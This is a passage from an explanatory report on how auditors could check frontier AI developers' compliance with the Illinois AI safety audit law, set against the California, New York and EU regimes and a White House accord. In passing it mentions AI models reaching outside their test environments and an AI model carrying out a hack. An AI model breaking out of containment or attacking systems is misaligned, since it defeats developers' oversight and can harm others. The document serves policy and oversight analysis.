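# Auditing compliance with safety duties for foundation models: what auditors must specify and what evidence they need

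## The laws, the companies they cover and what an audit is

An audit of safety duties is an independent examination of whether an AI developer did what a law, or its own published safety policy, obliges it to do. Audits are long established in accounting and in the regulation of factories and food, but they are only now becoming a legal duty for the companies that build the largest AI models. On July 6, 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill that makes them compulsory from 2028. Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the state statutes. California and New York have very similar safety laws that do not require audits. The European Union requires developers to test their riskiest models but lets them do the testing themselves. In September 2026,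 six American companies promised the White House that they would bring in auditors voluntarily. None of these laws or promises settles what an auditor should test or how much evidence is enough.

The duties concern foundation models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That count includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adjust a finished model), so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages. A company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if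 it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Only large frontier developers need an auditor.

Their central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Act does not cover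 biased hiring decisions or copyright disputes.

The framework has to address ten matters, including the capability thresholds at which a model might become dangerous, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers adjusted in training that make the model work), and the release review. For the release review, the developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must then do what it described. This duty is a useful example because it looks simple, but an auditor could check it in several quite different ways.

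### The parts of an audit

Every audit has a responsible party, the person or company that answers for what is being examined. In Illinois that is the large frontier developer. The developer chooses and pays a third party to do the audit. Financial auditing usually works the same way, which raises concerns about the auditor's independence. To address this concern, the Act bars the developer and the auditor from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids any fee that depends on the result. The auditor must also show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.

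An audit report is for users who rely on it because they cannot check the facts themselves. In Illinois, these users are the Attorney General, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the public. They all get a version the developer has redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, though the developer must keep an unredacted copy while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

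The subject matter of an audit is what the auditor examines. In Illinois, this is the developer's compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework duty, the requirement for a transparency report with each new model, the requirement to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The compulsory audit does not directly cover the duty in Section 15 to report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or the whistleblower protections in Section 20, although the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

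The auditor then needs criteria, the benchmarks for judging the subject matter. An auditor of company accounts has detailed accounting standards written by an outside body. An auditor under the Illinois Act has the text of Section 10 and, subordinate to it, a framework that the developer wrote for itself. For the release review, the statute specifies little more than the topic, so the developer decides who reviews, which documents they read and what finding would delay a release.

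Evidence is whatever the auditor gathers to compare the facts with the criteria. It could include the minutes of a review meeting, the version of the risk assessment that the reviewers had, or an interview with an engineer who objected. The Act gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted copies of everything the developer published under the Act. The developer may impose security rules. It can restrict note-taking and copying, and it can require the auditor to read the material on its premises.

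An audit ends with a conclusion. An Illinois report must describe whether the developer "substantially complied", set out and explain any material deviations, and assess in detail the developer's internal controls, meaning the procedures and mechanisms it uses to make sure it meets its duties. The report must also disclose the method, the kind of information the auditor reviewed, and any conflicts of interest among the people involved. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and the redacted text on its website.

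### Evaluations, inspections and certificates

In AI policy, people often use "audit" to mean testing a model, which is an evaluation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by what each produces. Safety testing, capability testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) generate evidence about what a model does, while audits, certification and similar activities check an existing claim or the person who made it.

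An audit can use an evaluation as evidence. Suppose biologists spend a week trying to get a new model to help with a pathogen, and write up what happened. Their work is an evaluation. An auditor of the release-review duty would check whether the write-up existed before the company decided to release the model, whether the people who decided had read it, and whether they followed the framework's rule for a result of that kind. The auditor might have the test repeated if there were reason to doubt it, but could in principle complete the audit without prompting the model.

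Regulators commonly use "inspection" to mean an examination by or for a public authority under legal powers. The company does not choose the inspector. The Illinois Act creates no inspectorate. The European Union's AI Office is closer to one because it has powers to supervise models after they reach the market.

Certification, which often follows an audit, produces a declaration that a product, system or organization meets a standard. Others can require that certificate before they grant access or make a purchase. Schwab and colleagues found the most explicit outside certification scheme among their twenty jurisdictions in a financial free zone in Dubai, where a data protection commissioner extended an existing power to accredit certifying bodies to cover AI. An Illinois audit does not lead to a certificate, and no provision makes the release of a model depend on a favorable report, so a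 developer with an unfavorable one may still sell the model. However, the developer risks a lawsuit from the Attorney General. The Illinois General Assembly capped the civil penalty at $1 million for a developer's first violation and at $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to have the audit done and failing to comply with one's own framework. Private citizens cannot sue under the Act.

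### How sure the auditor is, and of what

Accountants distinguish two levels of confidence, called reasonable assurance and limited assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state directly that the company complied in all material respects. Limited assurance requires less work, mostly questioning staff and comparing documents, and the auditor concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a failure. Auditors normally provide reasonable assurance on a listed company's annual accounts and limited assurance on its quarterly figures, if those are reviewed externally.

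Suppose a developer released nine models in a year. An auditor giving limited assurance might read the review procedure, interview the person who runs it and confirm that the log has nine entries. An auditor giving reasonable assurance might open the files behind the entries, compare the date of each risk assessment with the date of each decision, and search for any release missing from the log. Reasonable assurance costs far more and needs records that a company may not have thought to keep.

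Section 10(d) of the Illinois Act does not mention reasonable or limited assurance. It requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but does not identify the standards. The duty to describe whether the developer substantially complied sounds like the positive statement that goes with reasonable assurance, but the Act does not explicitly rule out limited assurance.

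Assurance can concern compliance or adequacy. A compliance finding is a conclusion about whether the developer did what the rule or its own framework says. An adequacy finding is a conclusion about whether the measures it took are enough to keep the risk acceptable. Either finding can be positive when the other is negative. For example, a safety committee may meet on the right day, read every document on the list and sign the form, but rely on tests too weak to reveal a dangerous capability. That developer complied, though its safeguards may be inadequate. Another developer may skip the required meeting and still release a well-protected model.

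Illinois calls for "an independent audit of compliance", which suggests the first kind of finding but doesn't entirely rule out the second. The release review assesses whether mitigations are adequate, so an auditor who checks it seriously will eventually have to decide whether a clearly unreasonable assessment counts as a review.

### Four regimes side by side

The Illinois Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start later. From the effective date, a large frontier developer must have a disclosure statement on file with the state to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and the whistleblower rules apply. Under the Public Act, the text as it became law, the framework duty begins on January 1, 2028 (Section 10(a)). The audit duty begins on the same day, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later (Section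 10(d)). Summaries of the law tend to give only the 2027 date, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's note, gives both.

On the first day that a developer must have an auditor, the auditor will therefore have no past period of compliance with the Illinois framework duty to examine. The Act sets neither a deadline for finishing the report nor the period it should cover. The first auditors may rely on older records, because California's framework duty has been in force since the start of 2026.

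California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. DLA Piper compared the three statutes as they stood in July 2026 and found them very similar in scope and substance, apart from the audit. All three require covered developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, and send state officials assessments of catastrophic risk and reports of critical safety incidents. The other differences are small. The California and Illinois laws include whistleblower protections, unlike New York's. The maximum penalty for repeat violations is $3 million in New York and Illinois and $1 million in California. Illinois legislators generally took the stricter version where the two earlier laws differed.

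The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model", which is close to what Illinois means by a foundation model. The Act places extra duties on providers of models that carry "systemic risk", which it presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must test their models, including by adversarial testing (Article 55), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. Schwab and colleagues note that even for these models, the rules do not require a third party to do the testing. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2, 2025, and the power to fine providers a year later.

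A Code of Practice gives providers a more detailed way to show that they meet the Act's duties. Signing it is voluntary, but providers that don't sign are still subject to the Act. *The Week in AI Governance*, by the commentator thezvi, reported that when companies first had to choose, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral committed to sign, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused.

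| Regime | Companies it covers | Main duties | Compulsory outside audit? | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; framework and audit duties only for those with revenues above $500 million | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk | Yes, every year | Act: January 1, 2027. Framework and audit: January 1, 2028 | Illinois General Assembly |
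| California, SB 53 | Large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Framework, transparency reports, risk assessments and incident reports to the state | No | January 1, 2026 | DLA Piper; Schwab and colleagues |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers whose frontier models they develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York | Largely the same as California, without the whistleblower rules | No | January 1, 2027 | DLA Piper |
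| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | Testing, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | No; Article 55 allows providers to test their own models | August 2, 2025 | Schwab and colleagues on the testing duty |

### The White House accord and the federal position

No federal statute requires audits of frontier developers. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The name follows an executive order, issued the same day, that directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Accounts from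 December name SpaceX, another Musk company, instead of xAI. Meta had turned down the European Code but signed the accord.

The two-page accord describes four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. This monitoring should include cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems the team finds. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" should also assess the controls. At the top, an independent board committee should receive reports from everyone else. The concern about break-ins came soon after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed cases of models reaching outside their test environments. Mascellino also reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and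 said that AI firms should police themselves.

The September text gave no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines in the White House's statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and it should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

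The auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards, which is awkward because those standards are the nearest thing the accord has to audit criteria. The company also writes them itself. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" leaves a company free to commission model tests instead of the examination of controls a reader might expect. Stan notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the reported commitments requires a company to publish the auditors' findings, so the natural user of the report is the company's own board.

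Legislation has made less progress. In July 2026, DLA Piper described the "Great American AI Act" as a bipartisan discussion draft released by two federal legislators. Under the draft, the federal government would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", which large frontier developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has enacted SB 384, which requires state officials to study whether such a scheme is feasible, and California legislators have proposed two bills on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405.

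Section 17 of the Illinois Act allows a developer to comply by meeting a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent. Among other conditions for designation, the federal text must require independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. The White House accord has no requirements, so in its present form it is very unlikely to qualify.

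### Outside the United States

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty other jurisdictions, including the European Union. They left out the United States and China because they wanted places that host no frontier developer. In the legal texts as of July 30, 2026, they counted 136 provisions on evaluation and verification of general-purpose AI, spread over sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. Six are in binding law, and four of those require an evaluation. Two of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. A third is a Brazilian judicial resolution under which impact assessments of AI in the courts need an audit. The other 130 provisions are in guidance, strategies and bills that have not passed, including bills in Kenya and Nigeria that would have a regulator accredit AI auditors.

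Ninety of the provisions provide for self-assessment and thirty allow for assessment by an independent third party. Some provisions count towards both totals because the instrument offers a choice. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests the frontier models that companies choose to submit, but cannot require companies to change them.

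Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions calling for safety testing name a test but give no threshold, benchmark or failure condition. An auditor working from such a provision could confirm that the test took place, but couldn't tell from the provision whether the model passed.

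## What the wording of the duties leaves auditors to decide

An auditor preparing for the Illinois Act would begin with Section 10 and turn each duty into a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. This is easy for some duties, such as publishing a transparency report by the release date. It is harder for duties that depend on words the Act does not define, or on a framework that the developer has yet to write.

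### Four kinds of duty

Section 10 contains duties to publish something, to follow a process, to keep commitments the developer wrote itself and, arguably, to achieve something adequate.

Duties to publish are the easiest to test. Under Section 10(c), a developer must put a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must contain seven items, including the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. An auditor can compare the page's date with the release date and check for the seven items. Judgment is still needed on what counts as a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, because the duty applies to those too and the developer's own framework sets out how it decides. A developer that updates its model every two weeks could treat a year of updates as minor.

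The duty to review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate" is a duty to follow a process. If someone kept a record, an auditor can confirm that a review took place within the year. It is harder to judge whether a one-hour meeting that changed nothing counts as a review. The phrase "as appropriate" also lets the developer decide whether the year's events called for a change.

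The third kind comes from the opening words of Section 10(a), which oblige the developer to "implement, comply with" and publish its framework. How far an auditor can test this duty depends on how specifically the developer words the framework. Suppose one company promises to have an outside team test every new model for at least ten working days, and to report any score above 40 percent on a virology test to the board. Another promises to consult outside experts where appropriate and to escalate significant findings. An auditor could find the first company in breach just by counting the days of testing, while the second could hardly break its promise. The Act sets no minimum level of detail for any of the ten matters that a framework must address.

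Adequacy is the most difficult kind, and no clause in Section 10 directly requires a developer's safeguards to be adequate. The word "adequacy" appears once, in the release-review duty. Under Section 10(a)(4), the framework must describe how, "as part of the decision" whether to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally", the developer reviews its risk assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations". The developer must also comply with its framework, so it has to carry out the review as described.

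An auditor can establish that such a review happened, who took part and which risk assessments they had available. "As part of the decision" implies that the review must be able to affect the decision, so a meeting held a week after the launch would not comply. "Deploy" is defined as making the model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. A company can therefore send a model to outside testers without first holding the review.

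The Act sets no standard for adequacy. Reviewers might ask whether the safeguards meet the thresholds in the company's own framework, or whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is low enough for the public to accept. If they ask only the first question, answer yes and record their reasons, an auditor who thinks the safeguards are weak can report as a compliance finding that the review took place. The auditor would need a standard from outside the Act to report that the reviewers reached the wrong answer.

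### Five undefined phrases

The release-review duty and the audit clause contain five phrases that the Act does not define. Each has at least two plausible readings, so two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", which could mean that it met most of its duties most of the time, or that it met the duties that matter most. Suppose a company released nine models in a year and reviewed eight of them as its framework prescribes. The ninth was the most capable, and executives released it without a review because a competitor had just launched. An auditor who counts the duties met would find eight reviews out of nine and a full set of published documents, and would report substantial compliance. An auditor who weighs each duty by the danger it addresses would report that the company had not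 substantially complied. If the company had instead reviewed all nine models thoroughly but signed every form two days after its own deadline, the first auditor would report that it had not substantially complied, and the second would report that it had.

"Material deviations" is similarly unclear. A deviation could be material because it made a catastrophe more likely, or because people who rely on the report would want to know about it. Suppose a release committee approved a model after reading an out-of-date risk assessment because nobody had sent it the current version, which happened to reach the same conclusion. An auditor who looks for added risk would leave the mistake out of the report because it added none. An auditor who considers what readers would want to know would include it, because the company's procedure failed and only luck made the failure harmless. The Act also does not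 settle whether a developer with one material deviation can still have substantially complied. Financial auditors have worked on materiality for decades, and the next section describes their methods.

The phrase "use it extensively internally" determines when a company must hold the review for an unreleased model. "Extensively" could refer to how many employees use the model or to how much work it does. Suppose six engineers spend two months running thousands of copies of an unreleased model to write the training code for its successor. If auditors count users, six out of several thousand employees is not extensive use, so the review is not yet due. If auditors measure the work done, this may be the company's most extensive use of any model, and the company has missed a review. A client note on the Act by the law firm Cooley paraphrases the phrase as "significant internal use", which seems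 closer to measuring the work done but is not the Act's wording.

An auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job. These could be only documents, or they could include the model and the equipment for testing it. Suppose a developer's write-up reports that a model failed nearly every task in a biology test. The auditor suspects that the testers used poor prompts and asks to repeat part of the test. The developer refuses and provides the full write-up instead. If "materials" means only documents, the auditor has received everything and can report compliance. If it includes access to the model, the developer has breached the access clause. That clause is part of Section 10, so the refusal would belong in the report as a possible deviation.

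The report must contain a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible. An auditor could describe in detail how the controls should work, or could test whether they worked during the year. For example, a framework might give a chief safety officer a veto over releases and a direct line to the board, but the head of product might go ahead with a release the officer had objected to while the officer was on leave. An auditor who assessed only the control's design would praise it, while one who tested its operation would report that it failed the only time it was needed.

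Law firms are already advising clients to expect the more demanding version. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that auditors will check whether safety staff have the authority and resources to do their jobs effectively. It lists controls that a company could document in advance, such as committee oversight of catastrophic risk, written procedures for escalating incidents and periodic internal checks against the framework. Cooley goes further and says that AI audits differ partly because they verify "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures". Such an audit would produce an adequacy finding. Section 10 doesn't clearly require one, so a developer could reasonably object to paying for it.

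### Duties outside the audit

The compulsory audit does not cover incident reporting, whistleblower protections or the annual disclosure statement in Section 18, because Section 10(d) requires an audit only of compliance with "the requirements of this Section" and those duties are set out in other sections. The instructions for the audit report also refer to "this Section" where they deal with substantial compliance and material deviations.

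Several law firms have described a wider audit. Latham & Watkins writes that the auditor will assess whether the developer substantially complied with "the Act's requirements". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a Skadden memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, refers to compliance with "the Act's obligations", and Cooley refers to compliance with the Act as a whole. These are short summaries for clients, and the firms may not have meant to take a position on scope. But relying on them could lead a company to commission a larger audit than the law requires, or a reader to take a clean report as evidence that the company reported its incidents on time.

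The statute contains one piece of support for the wider reading. Under Section 17, a federal law can stand in for the Illinois Act only if it requires independent audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting", on terms at least equivalent to those "required by this Act". This suggests that the drafters of Section 17 believed the Illinois audit covered incident reporting. But the words "this Section" are more specific and appear in the audit clause itself, so they would probably prevail.

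An audit can still cover incident reporting, depending on what the developer's framework promises about incidents. Suppose a developer learns of an incident on Monday and tells the state the following Monday, past the 72-hour limit. If its framework promises to notify the authorities within 72 hours, the developer has violated its framework and therefore Section 10, and the auditor should report it. If the framework only promises an internal investigation, the late notice still violates Section 15, but the audit report can omit it.

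### Which models count

Most of Section 10 of the Act applies only to frontier models, so an auditor has to know which of a company's models used more than 10²⁶ operations in training. This threshold may exclude more models than legislators expected. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less".

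"Most" allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above the threshold. One model above it makes a company of Anthropic's size a large frontier developer, which must hire an auditor. But the company owes transparency reports and release reviews only for its frontier models, so in Illinois it could release a highly capable model below the threshold without either. California has the same threshold and its law is already in force, so the question already arises there.

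Anthropic and the Illinois Act may not count computing in the same way. They seem to agree on the main point, since backslashN reports a clarification on Twitter that Anthropic's figure, like the Illinois one, includes reinforcement learning and other later training. The counts could still differ for models built on earlier ones. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ operations and releases it, then trains it for another 4 × 10²⁵ and releases it under a new name. If the company counts only the new computing for each release, both are below the threshold. The Illinois definition adds the computing used for modifications to that used for the "preceding foundation model", so the second release totals 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model. The Act also doesn't address distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. An auditor would have to decide whether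 any of the large model's computing counts toward the small model's total.

Outsiders can't settle such questions because they can only estimate the totals. The usual method uses the approximation

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters active for each token (a word or part of a word) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active parameters and trained on 120 tokens for each of them. That gives roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov thought 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens each more likely, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. The two guesses, both by a careful observer, are on opposite sides of the statutory line.

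An auditor inside the company could estimate compute more accurately from training logs that show the number of chips, the hours they ran, their maximum speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. The auditor would also need to know the number format. Chips typically perform about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Nesov gives a ratio of 4.4 for Nvidia's newer Rubin chips. The Act counts every "integer or floating-point" operation equally, so the same chips running for the same time could produce a model above or below the threshold, depending on the format.

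Illinois does not explicitly assign anyone to check a developer's count of the computing used to train its models. The disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts but not computing, though the state agency may require further information. A company that believes all its models are below the threshold would not file a statement or hire an auditor, so no auditor could correct a mistaken count. Where a company does have an auditor, an auditor who accepts its list of frontier models can show only that the listed models have their reports and reviews. If the auditor instead tests whether the list is complete, the training logs of unlisted models become "reasonably necessary" materials, though the developer may well dispute that they are.

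Anthropic has proposed a voluntary arrangement that could help. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor several measures, including how Anthropic allocates its computing power. This differs from the total computing power used for a single model, but evaluators with such access could probably work out that total too.

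The European Union's lower threshold of 10²⁵ avoids part of the problem, since both of Nesov's estimates are well above it, but it captures many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. Before Illinois legislated, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) had already recommended that regulators update compute thresholds as the technology changed and combine them with other measures. The Illinois Act does neither, except that it adds a revenue test, which applies to the company rather than the model.

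### How California and the European Union worded their duties

California nearly had an audit clause before Illinois did. Its legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and later signed the narrower SB 53. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply when an OpenAI model carried out a hack in 2026, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called this a mistake.

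Much of the Illinois clause resembles the one in California's SB 1047. Both require an annual third-party audit of compliance with "this section" and a detailed assessment of internal controls and of the empowerment of senior staff. Where they differ, SB 1047 mostly left the auditor less discretion. It required the auditor to report any identified instance of noncompliance, without the words "substantially" or "material", so the auditor would have had to report the committee that read an out-of-date risk assessment if the developer's rules required it to read the current one. The bill also directed a state agency to issue binding rules for the audits. But it obliged developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, an adequacy duty that auditors would have had to test against the rather open standard of reasonable care.

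The EU's AI Act also has adequacy duties. Article 55 requires providers of the riskiest models to ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, whereas Illinois only requires developers to describe their security practices and follow that description. Article 55 is also more specific about testing. Providers must evaluate their models with standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must document their adversarial tests. The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, adds more detail. Signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Illinois developers must review their safeguards, but Section 10 doesn't state what must happen after a bad review. The Code also sets deadlines for first reports of serious incidents, from two to fifteen days depending on the harm.

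A company that signs the Code still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so an auditor would be checking compliance with a clear rule whose threshold the company set. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattack. But they worry that the discretion it leaves to companies, and industry's role in writing standards, could weaken the limits on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision).

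*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) tries to break the duties in a different part of the AI Act into pieces that an assessor can check. That part covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as education and justice. The paper groups the obligations under eleven headings, splits each heading into smaller requirements, and attaches checks to each requirement. The checks are either controls, which concern procedures and records, or tests of how the system behaves. For human oversight, for instance, an assessor confirms that a person can take control of the system at any time and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions.

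An auditor could use the same method to split the release-review duty into separate checks on the date of the review, the people present, the documents they read and the reasons they recorded. But the method has limits. For red-teaming, the assessor examines "whether adversarial testing is conducted", which establishes that testing took place but not whether it was any good. Buscemi and colleagues also accept that other people could reasonably split the same duties differently, so two auditors who each built a careful checklist for Section 10 could still reach different conclusions.

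### The arguments for and against open wording

The main argument for open wording is that AI changes faster than legislation. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that lawmakers risk entrenching policies that don't work if they act early, and leave the public exposed if they wait. California responded by letting the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the claims. A statute that named particular tests could require companies to keep running them after they had stopped being informative. It could also lead safety staff to spend their time on the listed tests and neglect dangers the list didn't cover.

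The compute threshold, the most exact criterion in the Illinois Act, supports this argument. By Anthropic's figures, it already excludes some frontier models more than a year before the first audit, so an auditor can apply it precisely and still overlook them.

Open wording becomes a bigger problem as penalties rise, though. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties from a developer that breaks its own framework, but the Act sets none for a framework that is merely vague. A company's lawyers therefore have a strong incentive to remove dates, numbers and firm promises from the draft. Publication may restrain them somewhat, since customers and journalists can see when a framework becomes weaker, and the company must publicly justify any material change. The developer also chooses its auditor, so if five important phrases each have a lenient reading, it can look for a firm that prefers those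 readings without bribing anyone.

California's government now favors firmer rules. In November 2026 it published recommendations, summarized in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, which would also undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. These recommendations are not law, but Newsom has already signed the two California bills on auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Rules about who may audit do not determine what counts as a breach.

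Rapid change is a good reason to keep the names of tests out of a statute, but not to leave "substantially complied" undefined, since the meaning of that phrase has little to do with how anyone builds a model. The same is true of which records a company must keep of a release review and whether an auditor may repeat a test. Legislators could settle these points without writing current testing methods into law, or they could leave the detail to an agency that can revise it more easily, as SB 1047 would have done for audits. Illinois gave its agency no explicit power to write audit rules. The agency can recommend changes to the Act in an annual report to the legislature, and the first report is due on January 1, 2029, a year after the audit duty begins.

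## Methods from financial auditing: criteria, materiality and tests of controls

Illinois addresses audit method in one clause, which requires auditors to work "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants use "generally accepted auditing standards" (GAAS) to mean the rules issued by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which describes them as written for audits of financial statements. Auditors adapt them when they also examine a company's controls over its financial reporting. A safety framework is not a financial statement, so GAAS in this sense fit an Illinois audit badly. The drafters may have meant something looser, such as whatever standards professional auditors accept for this kind of work, but then an auditor has to choose among several.

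### Three candidate standards

The closest match in name is AU-C 935, the section of GAAS on compliance audits. AICPA's *CPEA Alert* (2022) explains that it covers how GAAS apply to such audits, and that an appendix lists the sections that do not apply. But AU-C 935 is mainly about public money. *AU-C 935 Compliance Audits*, a chapter in a Wiley guide for practitioners, defines compliance requirements as laws, rules and contract or grant terms "applicable to government programs". This definition covers the terms of a university's federal research grants, but an auditor would have to stretch it considerably to cover a safety framework that a company writes for its own models.

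AT-C 315, the AICPA's standard for compliance attestation, fits much better. An attestation is an accountant's report on a matter for which someone else is responsible. O'Reilly's *AT-C 315 Compliance Attestation* says the standard covers compliance with specified laws, regulations, rules, contracts or grants, whether or not their requirements are financial. Some electronic payment networks, for example, require their members to complete a compliance examination. The AICPA publishes its attestation standards separately from GAAS, so a lawyer could argue that an auditor who follows AT-C 315 has not followed what Illinois prescribed. That argument seems weak, since the standard that a literal reading would require is a rulebook for government programs.

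The usual choice outside the United States would be ISAE 3000, *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2013). It applies to almost any subject except past financial results, and auditors use it for sustainability reports, among other things. Firms outside the accounting profession can also use it if they follow ethical and quality rules at least as demanding as the profession's, which could suit an AI safety organization. It is less specific than AT-C 315 about compliance with laws. The IAASB (2026) has also amended it to deal with the use of outside experts. The amendments apply to engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so they will cover any Illinois audit under ISAE 3000.

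The choice of standard affects how sure the auditor has to be. ISAE 3000 permits both reasonable and limited assurance. AT-C 315 permits only an examination, which gives reasonable assurance, or "agreed-upon procedures", in which the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the results without an opinion. Agreed-upon procedures would not satisfy the Illinois Act, which requires the auditor to describe whether the developer substantially complied. The developer, which hires the accountant in Illinois, would also have to agree to the list of checks and acknowledge that it suits the purpose. An auditor who adopts AT-C 315 therefore has to give reasonable assurance, although the term does not appear in the Act.

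*AT Section 601*, an older standard related to AT-C 315, explains the method in detail. It comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. A successful examination under this standard ends with the opinion that the company "complied, in all material respects" with the listed requirements. The report also states that it is not a legal determination. An Illinois auditor would be wise to include the same statement, because only a court can decide whether a developer violated the Act.

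### Whether a company's own framework can serve as criteria

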